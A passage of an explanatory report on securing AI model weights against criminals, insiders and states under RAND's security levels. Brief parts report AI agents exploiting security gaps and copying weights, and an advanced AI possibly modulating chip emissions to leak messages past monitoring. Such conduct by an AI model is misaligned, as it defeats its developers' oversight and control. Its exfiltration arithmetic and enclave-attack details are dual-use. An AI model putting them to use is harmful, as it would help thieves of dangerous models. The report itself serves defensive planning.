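Suppose that SL4 slows a laboratory's research by 10%, which puts it 1.2 months behind after a year. If a theft would wipe out a four-month lead, SL4 is worth the delay only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 30 percentage points. This calculation includes only the developer's own loss. Nevo points out that companies bear a fraction of the harm from a compromised AI system, and that a company that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind its competitors. Companies left to themselves will therefore tend to choose a lower level of security than the public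 would want.

### Two worked examples

For a thirty-person company that adapts an open model to check shipping contracts, SL2 is a sensible target, with a few SL3 measures against insiders because a departing employee is the most likely thief. A thief could do little harm with the adapted model and could download the original anyway. The adapted weights would interest a competitor or a criminal who wants a ransom, but they lose much of their value once a better open model comes out. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) helps match safeguards to each stage of such a project.

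The customers' contracts may need more protection than the model. If one customer ships weapons for a defence ministry, a foreign intelligence service may want that customer's contracts, and the company should either protect them at a higher security level or refuse to store them.

The same thirty-person company would need at least SL3 if it trained a model that designs viruses or finds flaws in industrial control systems. The possible harm would no longer depend on the company's size, and a state might want the model. A company that cannot afford SL3 could have a better-protected organisation hold the weights, or leave out the dangerous training.

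The developer of a frontier model with strong hacking abilities should expect standard state operations and can't rule out a top-priority one. It will also have to protect the model's successors, so it will need strong security for years. This suggests at least SL4, or SL5 if a theft could cause many deaths. A developer still at SL2 can't reach either level in one step. RAND generally advises implementing one level properly before paying for the next, but a developer that must climb several levels within a few years should start early on the measures that take longest, such as changes to its data centres. Until these are ready, it can limit the danger by delaying the most dangerous training or keeping fewer copies of the weights.

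### Can any defence stop a leading state?

Opinions among RAND's experts ranged from the view that SL3 measures are enough against every attacker to the claim that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The pessimists argue, with good reason, that a working model is harder to protect than an unused file, which a developer could lock in a vault. The model has to sit in the memory of many machines, which technicians maintain and which contain parts from many suppliers. A state with a thousand specialists and several years needs to find only one way in. Measures strict enough to stop it might also slow the company so much that managers adopt weaker ones under the same name.

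Some security specialists distrust numbered levels because a company can complete every item on a list and still be easy to steal from. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security and SL5 for eight. An auditor can count the layers, but would find it much harder to establish that one stolen password or dishonest administrator could not defeat several of them at once. RAND accepts that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its real needs, and says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. But it also warns that without shared levels, companies can have wildly different ideas of good security, which matters when a breach would harm outsiders. The lists are therefore most useful for finding gaps, and the developer still has to test whether the measures work.

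Making a theft slower and forcing the attacker to use more resources is worthwhile even if a determined state would eventually succeed. The leading cyber powers mount only a handful of top-priority operations. If a developer's defences can stop a standard operation, a state has to use a top-priority one and give up another major target. Delay also reduces what the state gains, since three months uses up most of a four-month lead, and a longer operation gives defenders more chances to notice it. Nobody has published success rates for real attacks on defences of this kind, so estimates of the benefit rest on expert judgement.

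Better defences may also become available. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and protect them from a top-priority operation, and he expected full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the US government to develop the security tools now, so that developers can adopt them quickly if models become important enough, without slowing research in the meantime. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design is a serious answer to the claim that such protection is impossible, but nobody can be sure it works until someone has built such a facility and let skilled attackers try to break in.

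The argument from delay is weakest for a model that would remain dangerous for many years after a theft. If its developer can't reach the level of security that danger requires, better security planning won't fix the problem in time, and the developer has to reconsider whether to train the model.

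## Protecting the weights against criminals and insiders

SL3 is RAND's lowest security level that covers threats from both organised criminals and a developer's own employees. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* turned it into a list of 262 controls, which are specific safeguards such as requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code. The researchers adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue that the US standards body NIST maintains for federal computer systems.

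The controls on the list had to address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and a developer had to be able to introduce the controls step by step within six to twelve months. RAND's 2024 study gave criminals or insiders more than a minimal chance of success with about 30 of its 38 vectors, so the new list probably leaves out little except the routes that only states can use.

That timetable is hard for a small developer, since 262 controls in a year is about five a week. In its 2024 description of SL3, RAND also assumed a security team of two dozen people or 5% of the staff, whichever is larger. A company of thirty would then have only six people for all other work. Small developers therefore have to leave much of the security work to a cloud provider. Providers that sell to the US government already work with controls from the same NIST catalogue and can supply guards,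 locked server rooms and encrypted disks, but the developer still has to decide who may access the weights.

The order in which a firm introduces controls depends largely on which ones need others in place first. RAND treats moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems as a prerequisite for many of the other controls. A firm can buy login keys and basic logging tools ready-made and introduce them in the first weeks. Changing how engineers work with the weights takes longer, because they have to rewrite their tools.

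### Finding the copies and locking them up

Many insiders who put weights at risk mean no harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes the US government's definition of insider threat, which covers people who do damage "wittingly or unwittingly". An engineer who copies the weights to an old server to save time fits that definition.

An inventory records where each copy of the weights is, why it exists and who is responsible for it. At SL2, RAND accepts untracked copies made by researchers, as long as the developer either blocks copies that break the security rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, for example one each for training, research and production, and employees can't create another. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also recommends finding and correcting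 improper storage, from pretraining to inference.

A search for weights by file name will miss a copy that someone has renamed, split up or compressed. It may also miss checkpoints, the intermediate versions that a training run saves in case a machine fails. A late checkpoint can be almost as good as the finished model. Discarded machines may still hold weights on their disks, so RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes tracking these machines until they are destroyed.

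The developer then encrypts the remaining copies and keeps the decryption keys in a separate system, which releases them only to users who have proved their identity. Someone who steals a disk or copies the encrypted file can't use the weights without the keys. RAND's SL3 also requires that machines holding weights or keys be used for nothing else, so that an attacker can't get in through a weaker program on the same machine. Anyone coming from outside the building should have to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints to reach these machines.

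Encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because the chips compute with unencrypted weights. An attacker who controls a running server can read them from its memory. Confidential computing addresses this, but RAND requires it only from SL4. Encryption also fails if the same administrator can access both the files and the keys, since an attacker who steals that account can decrypt the weights.

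### Letting people use weights they cannot read

Under RAND's version of SL3, even authorised staff can't open the weights as an ordinary file. Instead, they send a request to a program that does the calculation and returns a result. RAND suggests three ways to arrange this, and a developer can use different ones for different jobs.

A certified interface limits staff to operations that the security team has checked. For the public service, it accepts and returns text. For researchers who want to adjust the model, RAND proposes two functions that keep the weights on the server. One runs the researcher's input through the model and returns the numbers from its last layer. The other takes corrections to those numbers and calculates how the input would have to change.

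An interface of this kind is hard to check. A function that returns only one weight at a time can still expose the model's weights if an attacker calls it a trillion times. RAND also warns against letting users choose their own formula for measuring the model's errors, because an engineer could choose one whose results give away the weights. Google DeepMind's paper cites 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker can gradually recover approximate weights or details of the architecture by querying even an ordinary API.

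A metered server lets researchers run any code they like but limits how much data comes out. RAND's example limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, which adds up to 3.5 gigabytes a year, or about a third of 1% of a one-terabyte model. That hourly limit is enough for reading results on a screen, since RAND estimates that a person takes in only about 100 bits a second, or 45 kilobytes an hour.

An isolated room gives researchers the most freedom. They can inspect the weights directly, on computers with no outside connections, but nobody may bring electronic devices in or take them out. A thief could leave with only what he can memorise or write on paper. RAND considers this promising but expensive, and guards may find it harder over time to spot hidden devices.

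RAND would allow at most 100 people to access metered servers, 50 to access isolated rooms, and 20 to copy weights. These permissions should expire unless someone renews them, so that people lose access they no longer need. No outside service should have access to the weights.

### Approval by two people, and hardware login keys

Developers sometimes need a full copy of the weights, for example to open a new data centre. RAND's SL3 requires several people to approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of security. It also requires at least two people to approve every change to sensitive code, such as the program that guards the weights. Otherwise a single insider could rewrite that program.

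A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose 20 people can copy the weights and each has a 1% chance of turning dishonest in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 18%, but the chance that at least two do is only 1.7%. The two would also have to find each other. However, the calculation assumes that people turn dishonest independently, and an intelligence service that has recruited one employee may look for a second.

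Two-person approval fails if people can get around it, so RAND warns developers to close emergency overrides and direct access to the files. It also fails if the second person approves everything without reading it, which is a real danger in a team of three engineers who sign off each other's work all day. A small firm can require a second approval for only a few actions, such as copying weights or changing who has access, and have someone outside the project give it.

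The rule also assumes that the right person is using each account. A hardware login key is a small device that stores a secret and uses it to sign a one-time message when someone logs in. The signature works only for the genuine website's address, so a fake login page can't reuse it. A thief can reuse a password, or a texted code if he is quick enough. RAND requires hardware keys for all sensitive actions from SL2 upwards, and suggests that users confirm again after about 60 seconds.

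Hardware keys do not stop insiders, who have their own, or malicious software that waits until an engineer has logged in. The procedure for replacing lost keys also needs protection, because an attacker could phone the help desk and persuade staff to issue one.

### Restricting what runs on the machines

Each extra program on a machine may give malicious software a way in. Under RAND's SL3, developers keep a list of all installed software, block any they know to be a problem, and use as little outside code as possible in programs that handle the weights. Staff devices must install critical security updates within two days and production systems within seven. Devices that miss the deadline lose access. These time limits stop attackers who rely on flaws the software's maker has already fixed, as the LastPass attacker did.

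RAND recommends enforcing security rules automatically instead of trusting people to remember them. It cites the millions of emails meant for the US military that went to Mali because the senders typed .ml instead of .mil. A developer can, for example, disable the USB ports on its computers, which is more reliable than telling staff not to plug in unknown devices.

Fast updating does little against a zero-day, and it helps an attacker who has tampered with a trusted supplier's update, since the bad version reaches every machine within days. To detect such tampering, RAND suggests keeping a protected master copy of all security software and frequently comparing it with what is running. The comparison won't help if the developer has also put the tampered update into the master copy.

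RAND's SL3 therefore calls for two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. A limit on outgoing data can be one of these layers, because it still works after an attacker gets in.

### How long it takes to move a model

An egress limit caps the amount of data that can leave a protected network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have taken more than 10 gigabytes, however he got in. The limit therefore works against unknown security flaws and trusted employees.

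The time needed to steal a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, or 560 billion bits. Copying it out takes about 93 minutes at 100 megabits per second, the speed of an ordinary office connection, and 6.5 days at 1 megabit per second. A model with 1.05 trillion weights is fifteen times as large, so it takes about 23 hours at the higher speed and 97 days at the lower one.

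A thief can steal a useful model without taking the whole file. Rounding each weight to 4 bits halves the size of an 8-bit model and leaves it working fairly well. Many large models also consist of partly separate sub-networks, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. It advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the model in memory.

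| Model and connection speed | Full 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy | One-tenth of the full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, 100 Mbit/s | 93 minutes | 47 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 70 billion weights, 1 Mbit/s | 6.5 days | 3.2 days | 16 hours |
| 1.05 trillion weights, 100 Mbit/s | 23 hours | 12 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 1.05 trillion weights, 1 Mbit/s | 97 days | 49 days | 9.7 days |

With RAND's safety margin, a cap of 1 megabit per second protects the smaller model for less than a day, so an attacker who starts on a Friday evening could finish before anyone returns to work. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines further defences, such as making the weights harder to compress or adding hidden marks that would identify a stolen copy. It also suggests limiting transfers between parts of a developer's system, so that an intruder can't quickly gather the weights on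 a less protected machine.

Small models have a further disadvantage. A developer can't set the cap on outgoing data below what its customers need, and a small model may have just as many customers as a large one. The cap in Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 standard relies on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and the standard requires other controls where that isn't true. A small developer should therefore rely more on narrow interfaces and strict control of copies.

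### How a busy API can hide a slow leak

An API that sends its customers 100,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, produces 3.2 megabits per second of legitimate traffic. A cap of 1 megabit per second would cut off more than two-thirds of it.

An attacker who controls the server behind this API could open a hundred customer accounts and have the server answer their questions with pieces of the weights disguised as ordinary replies. If each account receives 100 tokens per second, the leak adds only 10% to the traffic, which could easily be mistaken for a normal rise in demand. The attacker would have the whole 70-gigabyte model in about 20 days and the trillion-weight model in about ten months.

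A speed limit on each account is a weak defence against this. At 100 tokens per second, a single account would need more than five years to receive 70 gigabytes, but the attacker can open more accounts. RAND therefore wants developers to look for unusual patterns both within and across accounts. Warning signs include long connections and large amounts of output that isn't readable text. An attacker can avoid the second sign by hiding the data in normal-looking sentences, although the same amount of output then carries less data.

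*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced the answers the server sends. It combines this with identity checks on customers and a rule that no message may leave the server unless it answers a request. That rule stops a compromised server from sending data out on its own, but the server could still leak data in its answers to the attacker's own accounts, so the answers need checking too.

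Compression can also help the defender. Text compresses much more than weights do, so a developer that compresses its model's answers before sending them can set a lower cap on outgoing data without interrupting service to customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one. The weaker model asks the stronger one questions, receives answers a few bits long, and writes the full text for the customer. This would allow a very strict limit on the data leaving the stronger model, but the customer would get only part of its ability.

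RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, others ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that each side is right about some systems. A strict cap would barely hinder a research server that holds a trillion-weight model and returns short results. A cap on a busy API serving a small model would either block customers or allow the weights to be stolen within days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic uses egress limits.

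An attacker can also switch off a software cap by taking over the computer that enforces it. RAND requires limits built into hardware only from SL4 upwards.

### Logs and people

An egress limit slows a theft, which helps only if someone notices the theft before it is complete. Under RAND's SL2, developers record every sensitive action in a log that people can add to but not edit, so intruders can't erase the record of what they did. At SL3, automatic alarms also flag unusual activity, and staff regularly read samples of the log. The alarms compare current activity with a normal pattern, so they may miss a thief who was already active when the developer recorded that pattern.

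The developer also has to keep its logs long enough to cover a slow theft. RAND's baseline controls require camera footage and entry records at computing facilities to be kept for 90 days. Linwei Ding copied files from Google for about a year. If logs of similar behaviour were kept for only 90 days, most of the evidence would be gone by the time the copying ended.

A decoy, or honeypot, can help a developer detect attempted theft sooner. For example, the developer can place a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has reason to use. Anyone who opens the file has probably broken in or is looking for something to steal. RAND includes honeypots in SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work. A decoy is cheap, though, so a small firm loses little by trying one.

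RAND's SL3 also requires background checks on all employees, and thorough screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. These checks can reveal a false employment history or an undisclosed second job, but are much less likely to identify an honest employee who will later accept a bribe. Repeating them helps somewhat, but legal limits on what an employer may ask vary by country.

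Colleagues may notice warning signs that a background check misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department report that found that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A simple way to report concerns could therefore catch some thefts early, but in most of these cases there was apparently nothing to report. RAND also advises telling staff that the company monitors access to the weights, because this may deter potential thieves.

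Developers must now apply the same caution to software agents that work with an employee's permissions. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human staff. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for developers who train or test such agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit security gaps frequently, and name the copying of model weights as a particular concern. They recommend giving an agent only the access it needs and letting it connect only to approved addresses, through a gateway that the developer monitors.

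Background checks can't vet an AI agent, so developers have to rely on controls that don't depend on trust. Narrow interfaces and egress limits work the same way whether a person or a program makes the request. Two-person approval works only if agents don't count toward the two, because an engineer who has one agent prepare a change and another approve it is still acting alone.

### When researchers need the weights

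These controls make some research much harder. RAND acknowledges that many common working methods, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, do not fit any of its three arrangements because they give the user full access to the weights. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, such as which internal calculations lead it to give a false answer. Much of this work is safety research, so a developer that blocks it to protect the weights from theft may learn less about how the model could go wrong.

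For metered access, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher an allowance of one gigabyte of output a month. Reading that much at 100 bits a second would take two and a half years, but a computer can use it up almost at once. In a model with 80 layers that passes 8,192 two-byte numbers from each layer to the next, recording all of these numbers produces about 1.3 megabytes per token, so the allowance would run out after fewer than 800 tokens, or about 600 words.

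The researcher can avoid this by analysing the data inside the protected area and taking out only the result. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this for SL5, and they also recommend placing any system that handles large amounts of data inside the protected area from the start. The developer then has to provide computers and software there, and the researcher has to plan each experiment more carefully, since forgetting a measurement may mean running the experiment again.

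The researchers' allowances can also add up to more than the developer intended. RAND suggests a limit of perhaps 50 accounts, which could together take out 50 gigabytes a month. That is 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model, but the same proposal gives less than 1% a year as an example of a suitable total. A 70-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight is only 35 gigabytes, so an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take it within a month. A developer should set a limit for the whole group, then divide it among the researchers.

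Another compromise is to do the early work on a model that needs no protection. RAND's measures for the research environment focus on work with large trained models, not on experiments with smaller ones. A team can test its methods on a small or open model with any software it likes, then move to the protected model once they work. This suits a small firm, which probably has neither an isolated room nor the staff to run one. Researchers who study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models will still need time on the protected system.

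RAND argues that better interfaces can ease the dispute over how many people should have access to the weights, since a researcher who can't copy them poses less of a threat than one who can. This works only if people use the interfaces. If an approved tool takes a week to do what an engineer could do in an afternoon with a private copy, someone will eventually make the private copy. A developer should therefore ask its researchers which tasks the controls have made impossible, and fix those problems first.

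## Protecting the weights against the strongest state attackers

At SL3, a developer still trusts its chips, its buildings and most of its senior staff. SL4 and SL5 address operations by states, so the developer has to plan for all of these to be compromised. A state may know an unpublished flaw in any program on a server, so the weights have to stay safe even after an intruder takes over the operating system. It may have altered a chip before delivery, or may pick up the faint radio signals that electronics give off. It may get its own technician into the server room, or threaten the family of an engineer who has passed every background check. Capping outgoing network traffic does not prevent a state from intercepting radio signals or stealing a disk.

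A developer can work towards SL4 largely on its own, but Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that SL5 will need industry and government to act together.

### What the first SL5 standard requires

A task force led by Thiergart wrote the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* with security staff from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and government specialists. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The task force wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Like RAND's SL3 list, the standard builds on NIST's catalogue of controls, and later versions will add more ordinary controls.

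Everything that handles the most sensitive models goes on a network with no outside connection. Within it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", small separate networks that run only tested and digitally signed programs. Nobody may write and run code interactively there. Researchers and AI agents run their experiments on the wider isolated network and send requests to the enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can come back.

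This design rules out a public API. It is intended for a laboratory whose models are worth more for automating its own research than for serving customers. A developer that also sold access would need a copy of the model on a less protected network, and a thief could try to steal that copy instead. SL5 therefore makes most sense for unreleased models.

Several of the measures are very hard to add to a finished building or chip.

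| Measure | Threat | When to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, normally without windows | Break-ins, eavesdropping | Before construction |
| Radio shielding and separate power conditioning | Leakage through the air or power lines | Before construction |
| Entrances with two interlocking doors | Intruders who follow staff inside | Before construction |
| Armoured, alarmed cable routes out of the secure area | Wiretaps | Before construction |
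| Accelerators that isolate their own memory, encrypt their links and resist tampering | A hijacked server, physical attacks | Before the chip maker finalises the design |
| A vetting and monitoring programme for staff | Recruited or coerced insiders | Before anyone gets access |

The standard is stricter about electromagnetic leakage than commercial practice is. It requires racks in weight enclaves to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary the chips' emissions to send messages out. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that existing data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on such leakage outside classified sites, so a rented building may not have them.

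Tampered chips are harder to deal with, because a buyer can't see what is inside them. The standard calls for several suppliers where feasible, X-ray and electrical checks on critical parts, and tests on a sample of accelerators before the developer accepts a delivery. Sampling is more likely to find a widespread fault than a targeted attack. If a state had altered one accelerator in a thousand, a developer that tested 100 would have about a 10% chance of picking an altered one, and would need to test about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The tests also mainly check that the security features work, so a well-hidden backdoor might pass.

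The standard therefore requires two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, on links between buildings. A state that can get into one product still has to break the other.

The standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Staff at the upper levels must also report foreign contacts and give notice of travel. Vetting does little against coercion, because an honest employee has nothing to hide before being threatened. Two-person rules help more, because the attacker then has to coerce two people. A developer should also give staff a safe way to report pressure, or the first threat may succeed because the victim has no one to tell.

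Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a leading state, or whether suitable accelerators will be on sale in time. They have not chosen a figure for the speed limit on outgoing data. They also question whether certification by the company's own head of security means much, although their draft relies on it for the secure rooms.

It is also an open question how developers could spread one training run over several sites under the standard, as they increasingly want to do, and the answer could determine how laboratories train their models. The standard keeps each weight enclave inside one facility and bars direct network links between enclaves, so large transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. One suggestion, presented as speculative, is for sites to swap their updates once a day by physical delivery. If a training step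 takes ten seconds and the sites would normally combine their results after each one, they would combine them once a day instead of 8,640 times.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing tries to hide a running model's weights from everyone who controls the server, including its administrators. It runs the model in a protected area of the chip called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

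1. The chip maker builds a secret into each processor during manufacture and vouches for it with a digital certificate.
2. When the machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The processor creates a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts with a key that stays on the chip. The server's own operating system can't read that memory.
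4. The virtual machine checks the accelerator's identity and firmware (the built-in software that runs the device) and opens an encrypted connection to it.
5. The processor signs a report of the fingerprints, a step called attestation. The developer's key server compares the report with a list of approved software and releases the key to the weights only if they match.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them over the encrypted connection to the accelerator, which computes with them in its own memory.

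In this arrangement, an intruder who takes over the operating system sees only encrypted data. The accelerator's protection may still have gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other accelerators, so H100s working together must send their traffic through the host to keep it secure. The newer B100 adds both kinds of encryption, but no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode when the study appeared.

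Thiergart and colleagues object that Blackwell, the B100's chip generation, still relies on the processor to isolate the accelerator's memory and check its code. An attacker who breaks the processor's protection may therefore get past the accelerator's too. They want accelerators that can block the host's access on their own. They also want protection, which current products lack, against an attacker who runs several approved operations in an order that leaks data.

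Confidential computing also slows the machine. In Nvidia's earlier chips, most of the slowdown comes from encrypted transfers between processor and accelerator and from a delay at the start of each computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measures speed on a single machine with eight accelerators, and argues that transfers between machines are harder to protect. Large models often run across many machines, so a developer should test its own workload before relying on single-machine results.

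### Breaking the enclave with a $1,000 device

In October 2025, researchers published the TEE.fail attack, which works against the confidential computing of Intel, AMD and Nvidia. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. The researchers built it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The attack takes three minutes, and one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025).

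The attack exploits a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted data is identical both times. The device can therefore recognise repetitions, even though it can't decrypt anything.

This was enough to steal a signing key. To sign a message, the processor looks up entries in a table, and the digits of the secret key determine which entries. The researchers recorded what each entry looked like in encrypted form, watched which ones the processor fetched, and worked out the key from a single signature. The Intel machine was fully up to date and had trusted status.

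An attacker with that signing key can sign a false report for a computer that has no protection. A key server that relies on the report alone would send the attacker the key to the weights. Nvidia's accelerators have a related weakness. Their reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers were able to present a report from someone else's accelerator as their own.

| Attack | Access needed | Affected hardware | What the attacker gains |
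|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical access to the server | Intel processors with DDR4 memory | False reports of protection |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | A device at the memory slot | Processors with DDR4 memory | Secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | A device at the memory slot and control of the operating system | Intel and AMD processors with newer DDR5 memory; Nvidia accelerators through false or borrowed reports | Signing keys and false reports |
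| BadFuse, 2026 | Software only | AMD's EPYC Milan processors | The root secret behind the chip's keys |

BadFuse is the more worrying kind of attack for a developer with good guards, because it does not require touching the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers ran their own code on the small security processor inside the AMD chip, then used a flaw in access control to read the secret. The demonstration concerns one older processor generation, so it does not show that current chips have the same flaw.

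Intel and AMD said that physical attacks like TEE.fail fall outside the protection they promise for their products, and neither plans to issue a fix, SC Media reported. Intel told Goodin that full protection would involve significant trade-offs in cost. Nvidia said that physical controls, together with processor protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to its accelerators. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, so a software update would not solve the problem and customers will have to wait for new chips.

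The vendors have a point, since an attacker has to get into the building to install the device, and large cloud providers guard their buildings well. Critics object that customers often don't know about the limitation. Goodin found more than a dozen organisations whose public statements about these products were confusing, misleading or false. Customers also can't tell from an attestation report where the server is. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that it could be in a reputable facility or in "an attacker's basement".

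Confidential computing is therefore a good defence against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but a weak one against a technician bribed by a state. The developer can reduce this risk by restricting its key server to a list of individual processors known to be in a guarded building. The attacker would then have to break one of those machines, because a key from a computer bought on the open market would no longer work. Chuang and colleagues note that several blockchain services are already introducing such lists or checks on a server's location.

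### Dividing the work in a rented data centre

Most developers rent at least some of their computers, so they depend on the owners for part of this protection. In July 2026, NIST published a draft on the subject, Special Publication 800-239. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for gaps in that guidance.

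They divide the data centre into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, and the storage zone holds training data and models. The access zone handles connections from outside, and administrators use the management zone to configure and monitor the other three zones.

The access zone is more exposed than a supercomputer's because it answers queries from the public and brings in data from other systems. Monitoring is also harder because there are more machines, and they fail daily or even hourly, so a spy's interference could easily be mistaken for another fault. Accelerators often lack sufficient monitoring, and if the operator doesn't clear their memory properly between jobs, the next customer may find data left by the previous one. Training across several sites adds long-distance connections that an attacker can tap. The draft treats these connections as a risk to manage,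 whereas the SL5 standard would not allow them between weight enclaves.

Firmware deserves particular attention from anyone worried about state attackers. Many servers contain a small extra computer that lets administrators restart and update the machine remotely, even when the main system is off. An attacker who controls it works beneath the operating system, where most security software can't detect them. Malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation or a new disk, so the attacker may still have access after a developer has thoroughly cleaned the server.

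Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma". The tenant wants to keep its data private, the model owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from either. The draft does not assign each duty to a party. A law firm writing on Mondaq interprets the draft as making security a shared responsibility, with more emphasis on the operator.

A model owner should therefore specify in its contract who is responsible for what. The operator can reasonably take responsibility for the building, firmware updates and clearing memory between customers. The model owner should control the keys, the list of approved software and the records of who uses the weights. The tenant has to manage its own accounts and decide what data to send. The contract should also state who investigates an alarm that could involve all three.

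The draft has two important limits for a developer defending against a state. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff for separate work, although these are a large part of the SL5 standard. It also recommends confidential computing to keep data from the data centre's own operators. TEE.fail undermines that advice, because an operator has the physical access the attack requires.

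The July text is an initial draft, and Guo and Tomlinson took comments on it until 25 September 2026. It is voluntary for private companies, although the lawyers expect that a final version may be written into government contracts, as earlier NIST publications were. A developer can use the draft as a checklist now, but should look for a newer version before citing it in a contract.

### Guarding the keys

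When the weights are encrypted, the developer has to protect a small key, 256 bits in modern systems, instead of terabytes of data. A network connection capped at 1 megabit per second would take 97 days to leak a model with 1.05 trillion 8-bit weights, but only about a quarter of a millisecond to leak the key. The cap therefore doesn't help if the thief already has the encrypted file, perhaps from a stolen disk, and needs only the key.

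The SL5 standard therefore requires hardware storage for keys that the host computer can't read. It also requires two people to authorise any operation on the weights or their keys, at least one of them from the highest sensitivity level. Software can enforce this rule, but splitting the key mathematically is more reliable. In a simple version, the developer generates a random number as long as the key and combines the two bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. One custodian keeps the random number and the other keeps the result. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, but anyone with both can recover it.

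If a custodian loses their half of the key, the weights become unreadable, so the developer needs backups of both halves in separate safes. It should also change the key when a custodian leaves. This protects new copies of the weights but not an encrypted copy that someone has already stolen along with the old key.

### Steal now, decrypt later

Large quantum computers could break some of today's encryption. According to CBS News, the NSA in December 2026 urged agencies that work with national security systems to move to encryption that resists quantum attacks, and to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately. The NSA didn't address this advice to AI developers, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they support the change.

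Quantum computers threaten the two kinds of encryption that usually protect a model to different degrees. A developer encrypts the file itself with a single secret key, and as far as anyone knows, a quantum computer would weaken a 256-bit key of this kind but not enough to break it. When two computers first connect, they generally use a different method to agree on a key, and a large quantum computer could break older versions of that method. If a model is transferred using one of these older versions today, a spy who records the whole transfer could later work out the key and decrypt the recording.

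How much this matters depends partly on how long the data must stay secret. A rule of thumb associated with the cryptographer Michele Mosca adds the years a secret must last to the years the developer needs to replace its encryption. If the total exceeds the time until a suitable quantum computer exists, the developer is already late. Suppose such a computer is ten years away and the switch takes three. Weights that matter for one year are safe, because the total is four years, but a customer's medical records that must stay private for 25 years are at risk, because the total is 28.

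Nobody knows the real number of years, and AI may shorten it. Philip Reiner, who leads the SL5 task force with Thiergart, told CBS News that data already stolen is "on an even tighter clock than before". Most stolen weights will still be obsolete by the time anyone can decrypt them, except those of models with knowledge that stays dangerous, such as how to make biological weapons.

Digital signatures are a more pressing concern for the weights than old recordings. Accelerators check their firmware with keys that the manufacturer builds into the hardware. If a quantum computer could forge the manufacturer's signature, an attacker could install malicious firmware and steal whatever model the machine was running at the time. The developer can't replace a built-in key with an update, so it should ask suppliers about quantum-resistant signatures before buying chips it expects to use for many years.

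For large transfers, a developer can avoid part of the problem by delivering the secret key in person and sending only the encrypted file over the network. This also offers some protection if one of the new quantum-resistant methods turns out to be weak.

### What it costs, and whether governments should help

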